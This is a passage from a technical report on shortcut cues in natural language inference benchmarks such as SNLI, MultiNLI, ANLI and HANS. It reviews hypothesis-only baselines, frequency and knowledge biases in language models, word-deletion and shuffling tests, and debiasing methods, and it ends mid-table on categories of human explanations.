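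On SICK, the hypothesis-only classifier answered "neutral" every time. Lai and colleagues nevertheless describe SICK's phenomena, negation in particular, as so unevenly distributed across the labels that they are "easy to exploit". A model that reads both sentences can detect that only one of them contains "not", which a hypothesis-only classifier can't do. The classifier may also have failed to learn cues that do exist in the hypotheses, since SICK is small. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on SICK, where it reached an AUC of 0.625. (AUC measures how well a model's confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance.) So some of SNLI's cues also work on SICK, and a hypothesis-only classifier's failure is weak evidence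 that a dataset is free of such cues.

### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then used their classifier to divide each test set into *easy* items, which it labeled correctly, and *hard* items, which it got wrong. They scored three ordinary models, which read both sentences, on each part.

| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MultiNLI easy | MultiNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
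| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The MultiNLI figures are for genres that appear in the training data. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models "rely heavily" on cues in the hypothesis. The gaps of 20 to 30 points support this, but a model that used only the classifier's cues would score 0% on the hard items, because those are the items the classifier got wrong. Scores of 56% to 73% show that these models were also getting a lot from the premise. Some of the gap may also have other causes. Contradictions about sleeping are probably easy for a careful reader too, and the hard items may include more that people disagree about.

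Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing each cue across the labels instead of discarding the easy items. If a team removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and so become a new cue that the label is not contradiction. The team would also lose useful examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal.

### Overlap mistaken for paraphrase

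McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test for the overlap cue, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or by noticing that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. HANS distinguishes these two strategies with pairs in which overlap gives the wrong answer. It covers three rules that a model might have learned.

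| Rule: the premise entails … | Premise where the rule fails | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| any complete clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these rules. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in its training data where the first rule gives the right label and 261 where it doesn't, so a model that followed the rule would be right on 89% of these pairs. Even the exceptions may not discourage shortcuts, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by adding a second shortcut, that a negation missing from the hypothesis means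 contradiction.

HANS has 10,000 pairs for each rule, generated from templates, and the rule is right for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including ESIM and BERT. All four were almost always right on pairs where the rule works, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it fails, although guessing would score 50%. BERT did better on some kinds of sentence. It correctly labeled 49% of the pairs in which a clause after "if" might not be true, but none of the pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second.

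These models would have scored high on an equivalence category made up of active and passive paraphrases. The 2018 and 2019 results for particular models are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests are still useful, as are the findings about datasets that people still use for training.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write training and test items, and these models may have habits like those of crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with about a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT classifiers trained to see only the resulting hypotheses, without the premises, scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human hypotheses for the same premises.

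The models' hypotheses contain the same kinds of cue but are far more repetitive. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by putting people in a swimming pool. "Swimming" appears in roughly a third of its contradictions, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times. Mistral more often had people sitting on a bench. GPT-4's entailments often used vague words such as "individual" and "outdoors", and its neutral hypotheses added friends and enjoyment. A simple classifier using ten well-chosen words scored over 60% on each model's data, but on SNLI a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label.

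Wrong labels don't explain these cues. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. For example, a person swimming in a pool can't also be hiking in the wilderness, so labeling that pair a contradiction is correct. A benchmark of such pairs would have accurate labels, but a model could pass its exclusion category by detecting the word "pool".

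The hypothesis-only test also needs care now that many evaluations prompt models without training them on the dataset. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two models given only the hypothesis had F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below a random baseline of 33.3%, and concludes that the dataset resists simple cues. But a model that hasn't trained on a dataset has had no chance to learn its writers' habits. Without a premise, "neutral" is also a sensible answer to almost everything, and a model that always gives it scores about 17% if the labels are balanced and F1 is averaged over them. The low scores could therefore mean only that the models mostly chose one label. A classifier trained on the hypotheses would be a much stronger test.

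### Common verbs and hypernymy

Prompted models can have biases from their pretraining text, including one involving word frequency. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, so an inference from a specific word to its hypernym usually goes from a rarer word to a more common one. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, measured this for pairs of WordNet verbs such as "whisper" and "talk". On their scale, the hypernyms had an average frequency of 12.18 and the hyponyms 4.13.

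A model could seem to understand hypernymy by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb. Cheng and colleagues found that in all four datasets they examined, entailed hypotheses have more common verbs than their premises on average, though the size of the gap varies widely. In MultiNLI's entailments, verb frequency averages 72.7 in the hypothesis and 69.3 in the premise. In Levy/Holt, whose short sentences each link two names with one verb phrase, the averages are 24.3 and 10.0.

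To see whether models use the rule, they split Levy/Holt into items that fit it and items that go against it. All four language models did worse on the second group, by 8 to 14 points of AUC. The largest, LLaMA-3-70B, fell from 84.3 to 70.6. Part of the drop may occur because the second group is harder, since entailment from a common verb to a rarer one is an unusual kind of inference. But McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found the same bias in items that had no valid inference. They replaced each premise's verb phrase with a random one and the names with placeholders such as "location X". Three older models were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis had the more common phrase.

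### Known truths and world knowledge

McKenna and colleagues also tested whether models answer "entailment" more often when they already judge the hypothesis true. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail that he is a politician from Texas, but a model that has learned that he is one may answer "entailment" anyway. The researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and then gave it the hypothesis with a random premise. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if they had labeled the hypothesis true. In a hand check, 9.6% of the random premises entailed the hypothesis, too few to explain a doubling on their own.

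The next table shows how much this matters on ordinary Levy/Holt items. An item is *consistent* if answering from the model's belief about the hypothesis gives the right label, and *adversarial* if it gives the wrong one. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Consistent, real names | Adversarial, real names | Consistent, placeholders | Adversarial, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
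| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

With real names, two of the models score close to chance on the adversarial items. Replacing the names with placeholders makes it hard to recall facts about particular people and places, and it narrows the gap for all three models. Instructing the models to ignore background knowledge makes little difference.

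This bias imitates the world knowledge category. A reader using world knowledge correctly combines it with the premise, as when someone infers from Google's purchase of YouTube that Google now owns it. A model that has merely memorized that Google owns YouTube gives the same answer, and would give it for any premise. Poliak and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that would rule this out by requiring that a premise make the hypothesis more probable in order to entail it. Hypothesis-only cues like those in SNLI come from the dataset, but this bias comes from a model's general training, as *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out, so cleaning up a dataset's wording won't remove it.

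Newer models have a milder version of the problem. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models whether syllogisms were valid. Half had true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B when it answered directly.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
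|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% correct | 60.9% correct |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% correct | 98.0% correct |

Bertolazzi and colleagues summarize such a table as a *content effect*, the average advantage when truth and validity agree. Here it is half of [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or 34.8 points. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the effect fell to 9.6 points. For Qwen3-14B it fell from 21.3 points to 1.4. Reasoning can therefore reduce a language model's tendency to answer from belief, and a test that allows no reasoning will exaggerate that tendency.

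*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a shared task that uses 960 syllogisms, balanced across the same four cells, and lowers a system's accuracy score as its content effect rises.

### How to check a category score for inflation

The four-cell table works because it separates what the item tests from what could give the answer away. The same approach works for ordinary benchmark items:

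1. Tag each test item with its category and its label.
2. Use the training data to find the words with high PMI for each label, and record whether each test hypothesis contains one.
3. Count the items for every combination of category, label and cue, and note the model's accuracy on each.
4. Train a hypothesis-only classifier, and mark each test item as easy or hard.
5. Within each category, compare the model's accuracy on easy and hard items.

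The surface cue for exclusion is a word such as "not", "nobody" or "sleeping", and the cue for hypernymy is a vague word such as "person" or "outdoors". The numbers below are invented.

| Category | Label | Cue present | Items | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Contradiction | Yes | 120 | 118 (98%) |
| Exclusion | Contradiction | No | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Exclusion | Entailment | Yes | 24 | 5 (21%) |
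| Exclusion | Entailment | No | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| Hypernymy | Entailment | Yes | 60 | 55 (92%) |
| Hypernymy | Entailment | No | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Hypernymy | Neutral | Yes | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Hypernymy | Neutral | No | 60 | 46 (77%) |

The model's category scores are nearly equal, with 163 of the 200 exclusion items right and 162 of the 200 hypernymy items. But the exclusion score is misleading, because the model gets only 21% of the items in the third row right. Those items have negated hypotheses that are true, like "The man is not kayaking" for a man asleep in a tent. The cue for hypernymy has a much smaller effect. Splitting the same 400 items into easy and hard gives similar results.

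| Category | Easy items correct | Hard items correct | All items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 133 of 140 (95%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 163 of 200 (81.5%) |
| Hypernymy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 90 of 120 (75%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

The exclusion score is high largely because 70% of exclusion items are easy, compared with 40% of hypernymy items. If each category were half easy and half hard, and the model's accuracy on each kind stayed the same, it would score 72.5% on exclusion and 82.5% on hypernymy. On the hard items, the 95% Wilson intervals are 38% to 62% for exclusion and 67% to 82% for hypernymy, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

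The score on hard items doesn't measure a model's true ability, because cues are misleading more often among these items than in the whole test set, and a model that relies on them even slightly will lose more accuracy there. The easy items also include some that the classifier guessed correctly. The comparison between categories is more trustworthy than either score alone, and the most informative rows are those where the cue and the label disagree. A category with only one label, like mutual exclusion in MPE, has no such rows unless someone writes them.

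For a prompted language model, an analyst should add two more columns, one for whether the hypothesis has a more common verb than the premise and one for whether the model labels the hypothesis true without seeing the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the dataset could miss both cues.

### What debiased training recovers

Debiased training is meant to stop a model from relying on surface cues, either by changing the training data or by giving some items less weight. McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to MultiNLI's training data and found that models then failed less severely on HANS. This suggests that the training data was a large part of the problem.

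Román Jaimes applied the same idea to word cues in SNLI. For items whose hypotheses contain a strong cue, a language model edited the premise until the label changed. For example, it kept the hypothesis "The boys are outside" but changed the premise to put the boys' trampoline indoors. Each cue phrase then appeared equally often with the label it usually signals and with a different label, so it no longer predicted the answer. The training data for ELECTRA-Small mixed these pairs with ordinary SNLI items to preserve what the model had already learned.

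The extra training raised the share of items for which the model labeled both versions correctly from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI items fell by about one point, to 88.4%. But the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs and contained the same sort of cue phrases, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle cues that the training didn't target.

Other methods leave the items unchanged but weight them differently. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gave less weight to training items on which a hypothesis-only classifier was confident. Accuracy on SNLI barely changed (89.3% to 89.1%), while agreement with the classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

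That drop is hard to interpret because the paper gives two accuracies for the classifier, 57.7% and 45.8%. If all the numbers refer to the same test items, the lower figure must be the relevant one. A classifier that was right on 57.7% of the items and a debiased model that was right on 89.1% would both be right on at least 46.8%, so they couldn't agree on only 45.0%. A perfect model would agree with the less accurate classifier 45.8% of the time, so the method seems to have removed most of the excess agreement. But a classifier that scores 45.8% on SNLI, where others reach 67% or more, misses many of the cues. Mathew also reports that the debiased model still had trouble with negation and numbers.

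Removing one cue can strengthen another. Cheng and colleagues further trained their four models on a dataset of valid inferences about made-up facts, so a model can't judge them by remembering whether the hypothesis is true. But in that dataset's entailments, hypothesis verbs are nearly six times as frequent as premise verbs, the largest difference in any of the four datasets. The table gives AUC on Levy/Holt before and after this training.

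| Model | Fits the frequency rule: before | After | Goes against it: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points on items that fit the frequency rule, but no model gained as much as two points on items that go against it. The overall test score alone would have made this look like better inference.

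## What models still get right when words or premises are removed

Another way to look for shortcuts is to delete the words that an inference depends on and see whether a model still gets the label right. For example, without nouns, the premise "A woman is playing a violin" and the hypothesis "A woman is playing an instrument" become "A is playing a" and "A is playing an". The violin and the instrument are no longer mentioned, so accuracy on items like this should fall to chance. If it stays higher, the model must be getting the label from something else.

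Models start from different accuracies, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, compare them by the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

R = 100 × (s_perturbed − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the original items, s_perturbed is accuracy on the altered ones, and c is chance, which is 33.3% for three labels. An R of 100 means accuracy did not drop, and an R of 0 means it fell to chance. RoBERTa scores 87.8% on MultiNLI and 72.8% after the nouns are deleted, so R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72.

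### Deleting a class of words

*NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiments of this kind on MultiNLI and ANLI. The team automatically tagged each word's part of speech and deleted one class at a time. The accuracy of BERT, trained on ordinary MultiNLI items, fell from 83.7% to 69.8% without nouns and to 74.0% without verbs. On the first round of ANLI, a larger RoBERTa model fell from 73.8% to 43.7% without nouns, and on the other two rounds it scored within three points of chance. The team concluded that MultiNLI contains many more cues than ANLI.

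Some of the accuracy that remains after nouns are deleted is legitimate, because the deletion removes relations between nouns but leaves other relations in place. In one MultiNLI pair that BERT labeled correctly, the premise had become "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". A reader can tell from "not all" and "every single" that the label is contradiction, without knowing what the sentences are about. But BERT also correctly answered "entailment" for "The, or Where the?" and "The of saving", where the remaining words give a reader no basis for the label.

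A model might also guess the missing words, since models like RoBERTa learn by filling in blanks in text. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) tested this on a paraphrase dataset in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*. RoBERTa guessed a sentence's first noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, but only 14.7% when the other nouns were missing too. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%. Guessing could restore some inferences, though probably only a minority of those that depend on nouns.

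A score alone can mislead. In a 2022 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, RoBERTa scored 47.3% on RTE after training on data without nouns. They point out that 131 of the 277 test items, also 47.3%, are entailments, so the model had probably answered "entailment" every time. When they repeated the training, it scored 62.9%.

### Shuffling the words

Shuffling a sentence keeps every word but destroys the structure. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took RTE pairs that their models had labeled correctly, half of them entailments, and shuffled the words of each hypothesis. The models gave the same answer as before for 75.7% of the pairs. A model that labeled every shuffled pair "not entailment" would have scored 50%, because that was the original answer for half of the pairs. Even if every changed answer was on an entailment pair, the models still labeled about half of those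 pairs "entailment" after shuffling.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words in both sentences of each pair in 100 different ways. For 98.7% of MultiNLI items, RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one of the 100 versions, but a program that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A more useful figure is 70.7%, the share of shuffled versions RoBERTa labeled correctly when it had also labeled the original pair correctly.

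Two experts labeled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. The team had picked versions that RoBERTa labeled correctly, so these scores don't show that RoBERTa reads jumbled text better than people do. But the first expert's score suggests that a person can work out many labels from the words alone, so a model's success on shuffled items is not all due to shortcuts.

These tests also require a model to label nonsense. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) describes models as treating invalid inputs as meaningful, but reports that simple training methods can teach them to reject such inputs. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to assign equal probability to every label when given shuffled pairs. The share of MultiNLI items with at least one correctly labeled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on ordinary items stayed at about 91%.

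### Eight language models without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiments in November 2026 with eight language models, prompting them without training on the task. They compared the results with those of encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa that had been trained on inference data.

Deleting words made many of the language models favor a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave one answer to 87% of MultiNLI items without nouns, compared with 52% of the originals. To correct for this without using the true labels, the study subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on each item, then picked the answer with the highest result. This raised DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI from 22 to 49, so more than half of what the model retained did not show in its raw accuracy.

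| System | MultiNLI accuracy | R, no nouns | R, no verbs | ANLI accuracy | R, no nouns | R, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 81 | 56.1% | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 74 | 75.2% | 29 | 60 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 79 | 61.6% | 19 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 76 | 51.4% | 14 | 50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 66 | 55.6% | 25 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71 | 71.4% | 26 | 64 |
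| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 64 | 57.7% | 25 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 (raw answers) | 80.7% | 36 | 50 | 63.6% | 23 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning, raw answers) | 71.8% | 43 | 60 | 77.9% | 38 | 68 |

The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds, and RoBERTa's come from a larger version of the model. Without nouns, the systems that answer directly retain 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, since the larger of the two OLMo models, which learned from the same data, retains just two points more on MultiNLI and five more on ANLI. Showing the OLMo models five solved examples with the nouns removed helped no more than showing them five ordinary examples.

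Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retains about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. This may be partly because the study could not correct its results for any bias toward one answer, since Grok returns no answer scores. That correction made a large difference to DeepSeek on MultiNLI. The paper reports that every other system retains at least twice as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI, but its table gives Mistral, the other model without corrected scores, 36% on MultiNLI and 23% on ANLI. Grok also answered only 400 items per task. Its result justifies testing more reasoning models but is not enough to conclude that they generally retain as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI.

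Besides cues, another possible explanation for the gap between the two datasets is that deleting nouns removes more of an ANLI item than of a MultiNLI item. ANLI's passages are long and full of names. Among the eight classes of words counted in 2021, nouns make up 33% of the words in MultiNLI's test data but 52% in ANLI's first round.

### Checking for memorized items

MultiNLI has been public for years, so a language model may have seen its items before and could recognize them even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

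1. *Guessing a hidden word.* They hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. When the word didn't appear elsewhere in the item, Qwen guessed it in 29% of MultiNLI items and in 27% to 34% of ANLI items, depending on the round.
2. *Measuring surprise.* They scored how probable each model found the least likely words in an item. OLMo 3 32B found the first two rounds of ANLI the most familiar, probably because their passages come from Wikipedia.
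3. *Searching the training data.* OLMo's pretraining text is public, so they searched an earlier version of it for runs of 13 words from the benchmarks. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MultiNLI's. Hypotheses long enough to check rarely turned up in either.

Memorized text does not seem to explain the results. Models cope worse with ANLI, even though they are more likely to have seen its passages. Finding an item's premise in the training data also did not predict a smaller loss. In seven of the study's 80 such comparisons, the 95% interval excluded zero, but the differences went in both directions, and about four would be expected by chance.

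The search would miss paraphrased copies. A model may also be familiar with a premise without having memorized the label. The closed models' training data are unknown, so these checks can't rule out that those models have seen MultiNLI's labels.

If models instead rely on surface cues, they should lose less accuracy on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right (easy items) than on hard ones, but only while the cue words remain. On MultiNLI, this held for Qwen and both OLMo models. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on easy items than on hard ones. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "not", "no" and "never", the three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 more points on easy items than on hard ones.

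The other models didn't show this pattern consistently. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 more points on easy items when nouns were missing. So the evidence from MultiNLI itself is good for three models and unclear for the rest.

### New items with and without cues

The most convincing test uses 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. The premises come from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote hypotheses in two styles. In one, they used MultiNLI's original instructions and examples from its training data. In the other, they had to avoid well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labeled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only pairs where the labels matched.

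This left 168 items in MultiNLI's style and 148 cue-free items, plus 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article. Negation words appear in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scores 65.5% on the MultiNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free items, so the latter aren't entirely free of cues.

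The table shows R for each style of item.

| Model | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
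| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When nouns are removed, all eight models retain more accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remain, all seven models tested retain more on the cue-free items. Removing the nouns lowers accuracy more than removing every adjective, adverb and function word on cue-free items, but less on MultiNLI-style items. The cue-free result would be expected if those labels depend mainly on what the nouns mean.

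The samples are small enough that, by a rough calculation, the 95% margin on each model's difference between the two styles is about 16 points. Only Qwen and the two OLMo models therefore score clearly higher on MultiNLI-style items without nouns. The models also answered the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. The reversal is harder to attribute to chance, because an unusually easy set of items should have stayed easier under both deletions.

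The items have other weaknesses. Most received a label from just one volunteer, none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer. Keeping only items where everyone agreed probably made both sets easier than MultiNLI. All the results also depend on a single prompt template per task, although comparisons between deletions use the same template.

The models label 93% to 98% of the cue-free items correctly when no words are removed, so they can draw these inferences without the usual cues. The deletions show that a model can often find the right label for a MultiNLI item from either the meaning of the sentences or the writer's habits. A model can get the same score either way, so its score isn't evidence of which one it used.

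Known types of cues also explain only part of the performance that remains. Even on cue-free items, the models retain 37% to 57% when nouns are removed, more than any of the systems that answer directly retains on ANLI. Relations between the remaining words, correct guesses about the missing ones, and cues the writers failed to avoid could all contribute.

### When a model already knows the answer

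A model can also answer correctly without the premise by using knowledge of the subject. To examine this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages that contain the evidence. They altered the passages for 1,519 yes/no questions and left the questions, which serve as the hypotheses, unchanged.

The questions had few useful surface cues. A classifier that saw only the question scored 64.5% on recent test sets, just below the 64.9% from always giving the more common answer. Yet without the passage, the five models compared retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by AUC. On MultiNLI without premises, they retained 26% to 51%.

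With only nouns and verbs left, the models retained 83% to 96% on BioASQ but only 38% to 47% on MultiNLI. The BioASQ questions were left intact, and even without the other words, a question about a drug and a disease is recognizable from its nouns. The cues in MultiNLI are often words like "not", which this deletion removes.

Prior knowledge makes BioASQ a poor test of whether a model can use evidence. GPT-4o's AUC was only five points higher with the benchmark's passages than without them. McKenna and colleagues found a similar problem in inference items about real people and places.

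### Replacing the premise

Deleting the premise can give misleading results because a model trained only on sentence pairs may behave oddly when one sentence is missing, whether or not it normally uses both. Replacing the premise with another real sentence avoids this problem.

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, replaced SNLI premises with the sentence "Something is happening." They compared RoBERTa with two methods that first turn the premise into a picture. One method asks GPT-4o which label fits the picture and the hypothesis. The other ranks a premise's hypotheses by how closely they match the picture, then labels the best match as entailment and the worst as contradiction.

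| Method, with an uninformative premise | Easy items | Hard items | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 51.4% | 28.1% | 23.3 |
| Picture ranking | 42.0% | 29.8% | 12.2 |
| Questions about the picture | 45.5% | 37.0% | 8.5 |

The scores measure how often a method still gives the label that belonged to the original premise. When the premise is replaced with "Something is happening", the sensible answer is nearly always neutral. The study's percentages imply that 88 of the 276 easy items and 70 of the 285 hard ones are neutral, so a careful reader who always answered neutral would score about 32% on the easy items and 25% on the hard ones, a gap of seven points without any bias. The gap for questions about the picture is barely larger. RoBERTa's gap is more than three times as large, which is strong evidence that it can predict many labels from the hypothesis.

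With the real premises, however, the picture methods were less accurate than RoBERTa, which got 83.1% of the hard items right, compared with 74.7% for the better picture method. The picture methods have particular trouble with neutral items. A caption may say only that some men are by the water, but a picture has to show a lake, a river or the sea, so "The men are by the lake" becomes either true or false.

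In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with a random one from another item. They counted how often models changed their answers on items they had first labeled entailment or contradiction. Models trained on RTE changed at least 97% of these answers. Models trained on MultiNLI changed only 47% to 82%, so they often gave the same label regardless of the premise.

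Adding mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data largely fixed this. For one model, T5-large, the share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%. As with shuffling, the benchmark score did not reflect the improvement. However, a model that judges only by word overlap can also pass this test, because random pairs share few words and so it will change its answer.

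Elazar and colleagues excluded SNLI because of the same-event convention. When they paired SNLI captions and hypotheses at random, only 70% of the 50 pairs they checked were neutral. Many captions mention a man or a woman, so two unrelated scenes can count as contradictory descriptions of one person.

A model that can guess a label from the hypothesis alone may still use the premise when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with 300 SNLI items that a simple model could get right, probably through cues in most cases. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", for example, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

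RoBERTa gave the new label for about 73% of these items, although the hypothesis still contained the old cues. Its accuracy was at least 76% for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when neutral items were changed to entailments. So RoBERTa usually followed the premise when it conflicted with the cue, but not reliably enough to justify the title's unqualified "they don't".

### Which categories deletion could test

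None of these studies tagged its items with the word relation that the label depends on, so they don't measure how well a model handles hypernymy or exclusion. But different deletions affect different relations. The next table gives the range of R for the four models with public weights in the 2026 study. The middle column is this report's interpretation.

| Words deleted | Relations this can remove | R on MultiNLI | R on ANLI |
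|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | Couch and sofa, crow and bird, cat and dog; facts about named people and places | 47–70 | 14–29 |
| Verbs | Climbing and scaling, whispering and talking, sitting and standing | 66–79 | 49–60 |
| Adjectives | Happy and joyful, hot and cold | 77–82 | 64–72 |
| Adverbs | Early and late; negation with "not" or "never" | 73–77 | 82–84 |
| Numbers | Five and seven; arithmetic | 96–98 | 65–71 |

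Deleting numbers barely affects performance on MultiNLI but removes about a third of the models' above-chance performance on ANLI, which is consistent with the many ANLI items tagged as numerical. Adverbs are the only word class here whose removal hurts performance more on MultiNLI than on ANLI. The tagging scheme counts "not" as an adverb, so the models may be losing a cue. But removing "not" also changes the meaning of a sentence like "The man is not asleep", so even a model that understood negation perfectly would lose accuracy.

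A more precise test would delete from tagged items only the two words whose relation decides the label, such as "violin" and "instrument". For comparison, it would then delete two other nouns from the same item. If a model uses the relation, the first deletion should reduce its accuracy more. The items would need a mix of labels, since a model that answers "entailment" by default could otherwise be correct without either word. Testing mutual exclusion between activities would require longer deletions, because removing the nouns from "working at a computer" and "doing yoga" still leaves "working" and "doing".

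World knowledge is the hardest category to test by removing words, because it doesn't depend on any one class of words. For example, the inference that someone giving directions is standing is lost if either "giving" or "directions" is removed. Testing whether a model uses the premise also requires invented places or facts, so that the model can't answer from memory.

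## Whether an item has one category: evidence from human explanations

Deleting the two words that decide an item's label only makes sense if two such words exist and an annotator can identify them. Hand tagging relies on much the same assumption. One way to test it is to ask several people why they chose a label. If they give the same kind of reason, the category is plausibly a property of the item; otherwise, it depends at least partly on how each reader reached the label.

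### Eight kinds of reason

The e-SNLI dataset adds written explanations to SNLI. Crowd workers saw each pair with its label and explained why the label was right. *LITEX* (2025) sorts such explanations into eight categories, six that rely on the text alone and two that use outside knowledge.

| Category | What the explanation relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Two phrases for the same thing | The person biking is the naked man |
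| Syntactic | The same meaning in a different structure | The hypothesis rephrases the premise |
| Semantic | Synonyms, antonyms, more general words | Three men are people |
| Pragmatic | What the wording implies | A girl who takes off her shoes is barefoot |
| Absence of mention | Something the premise leaves out | The premise doesn't mention a lake |
| Logical structure conflict | Exclusivity, or words like "only" and "none" | Three is not two |
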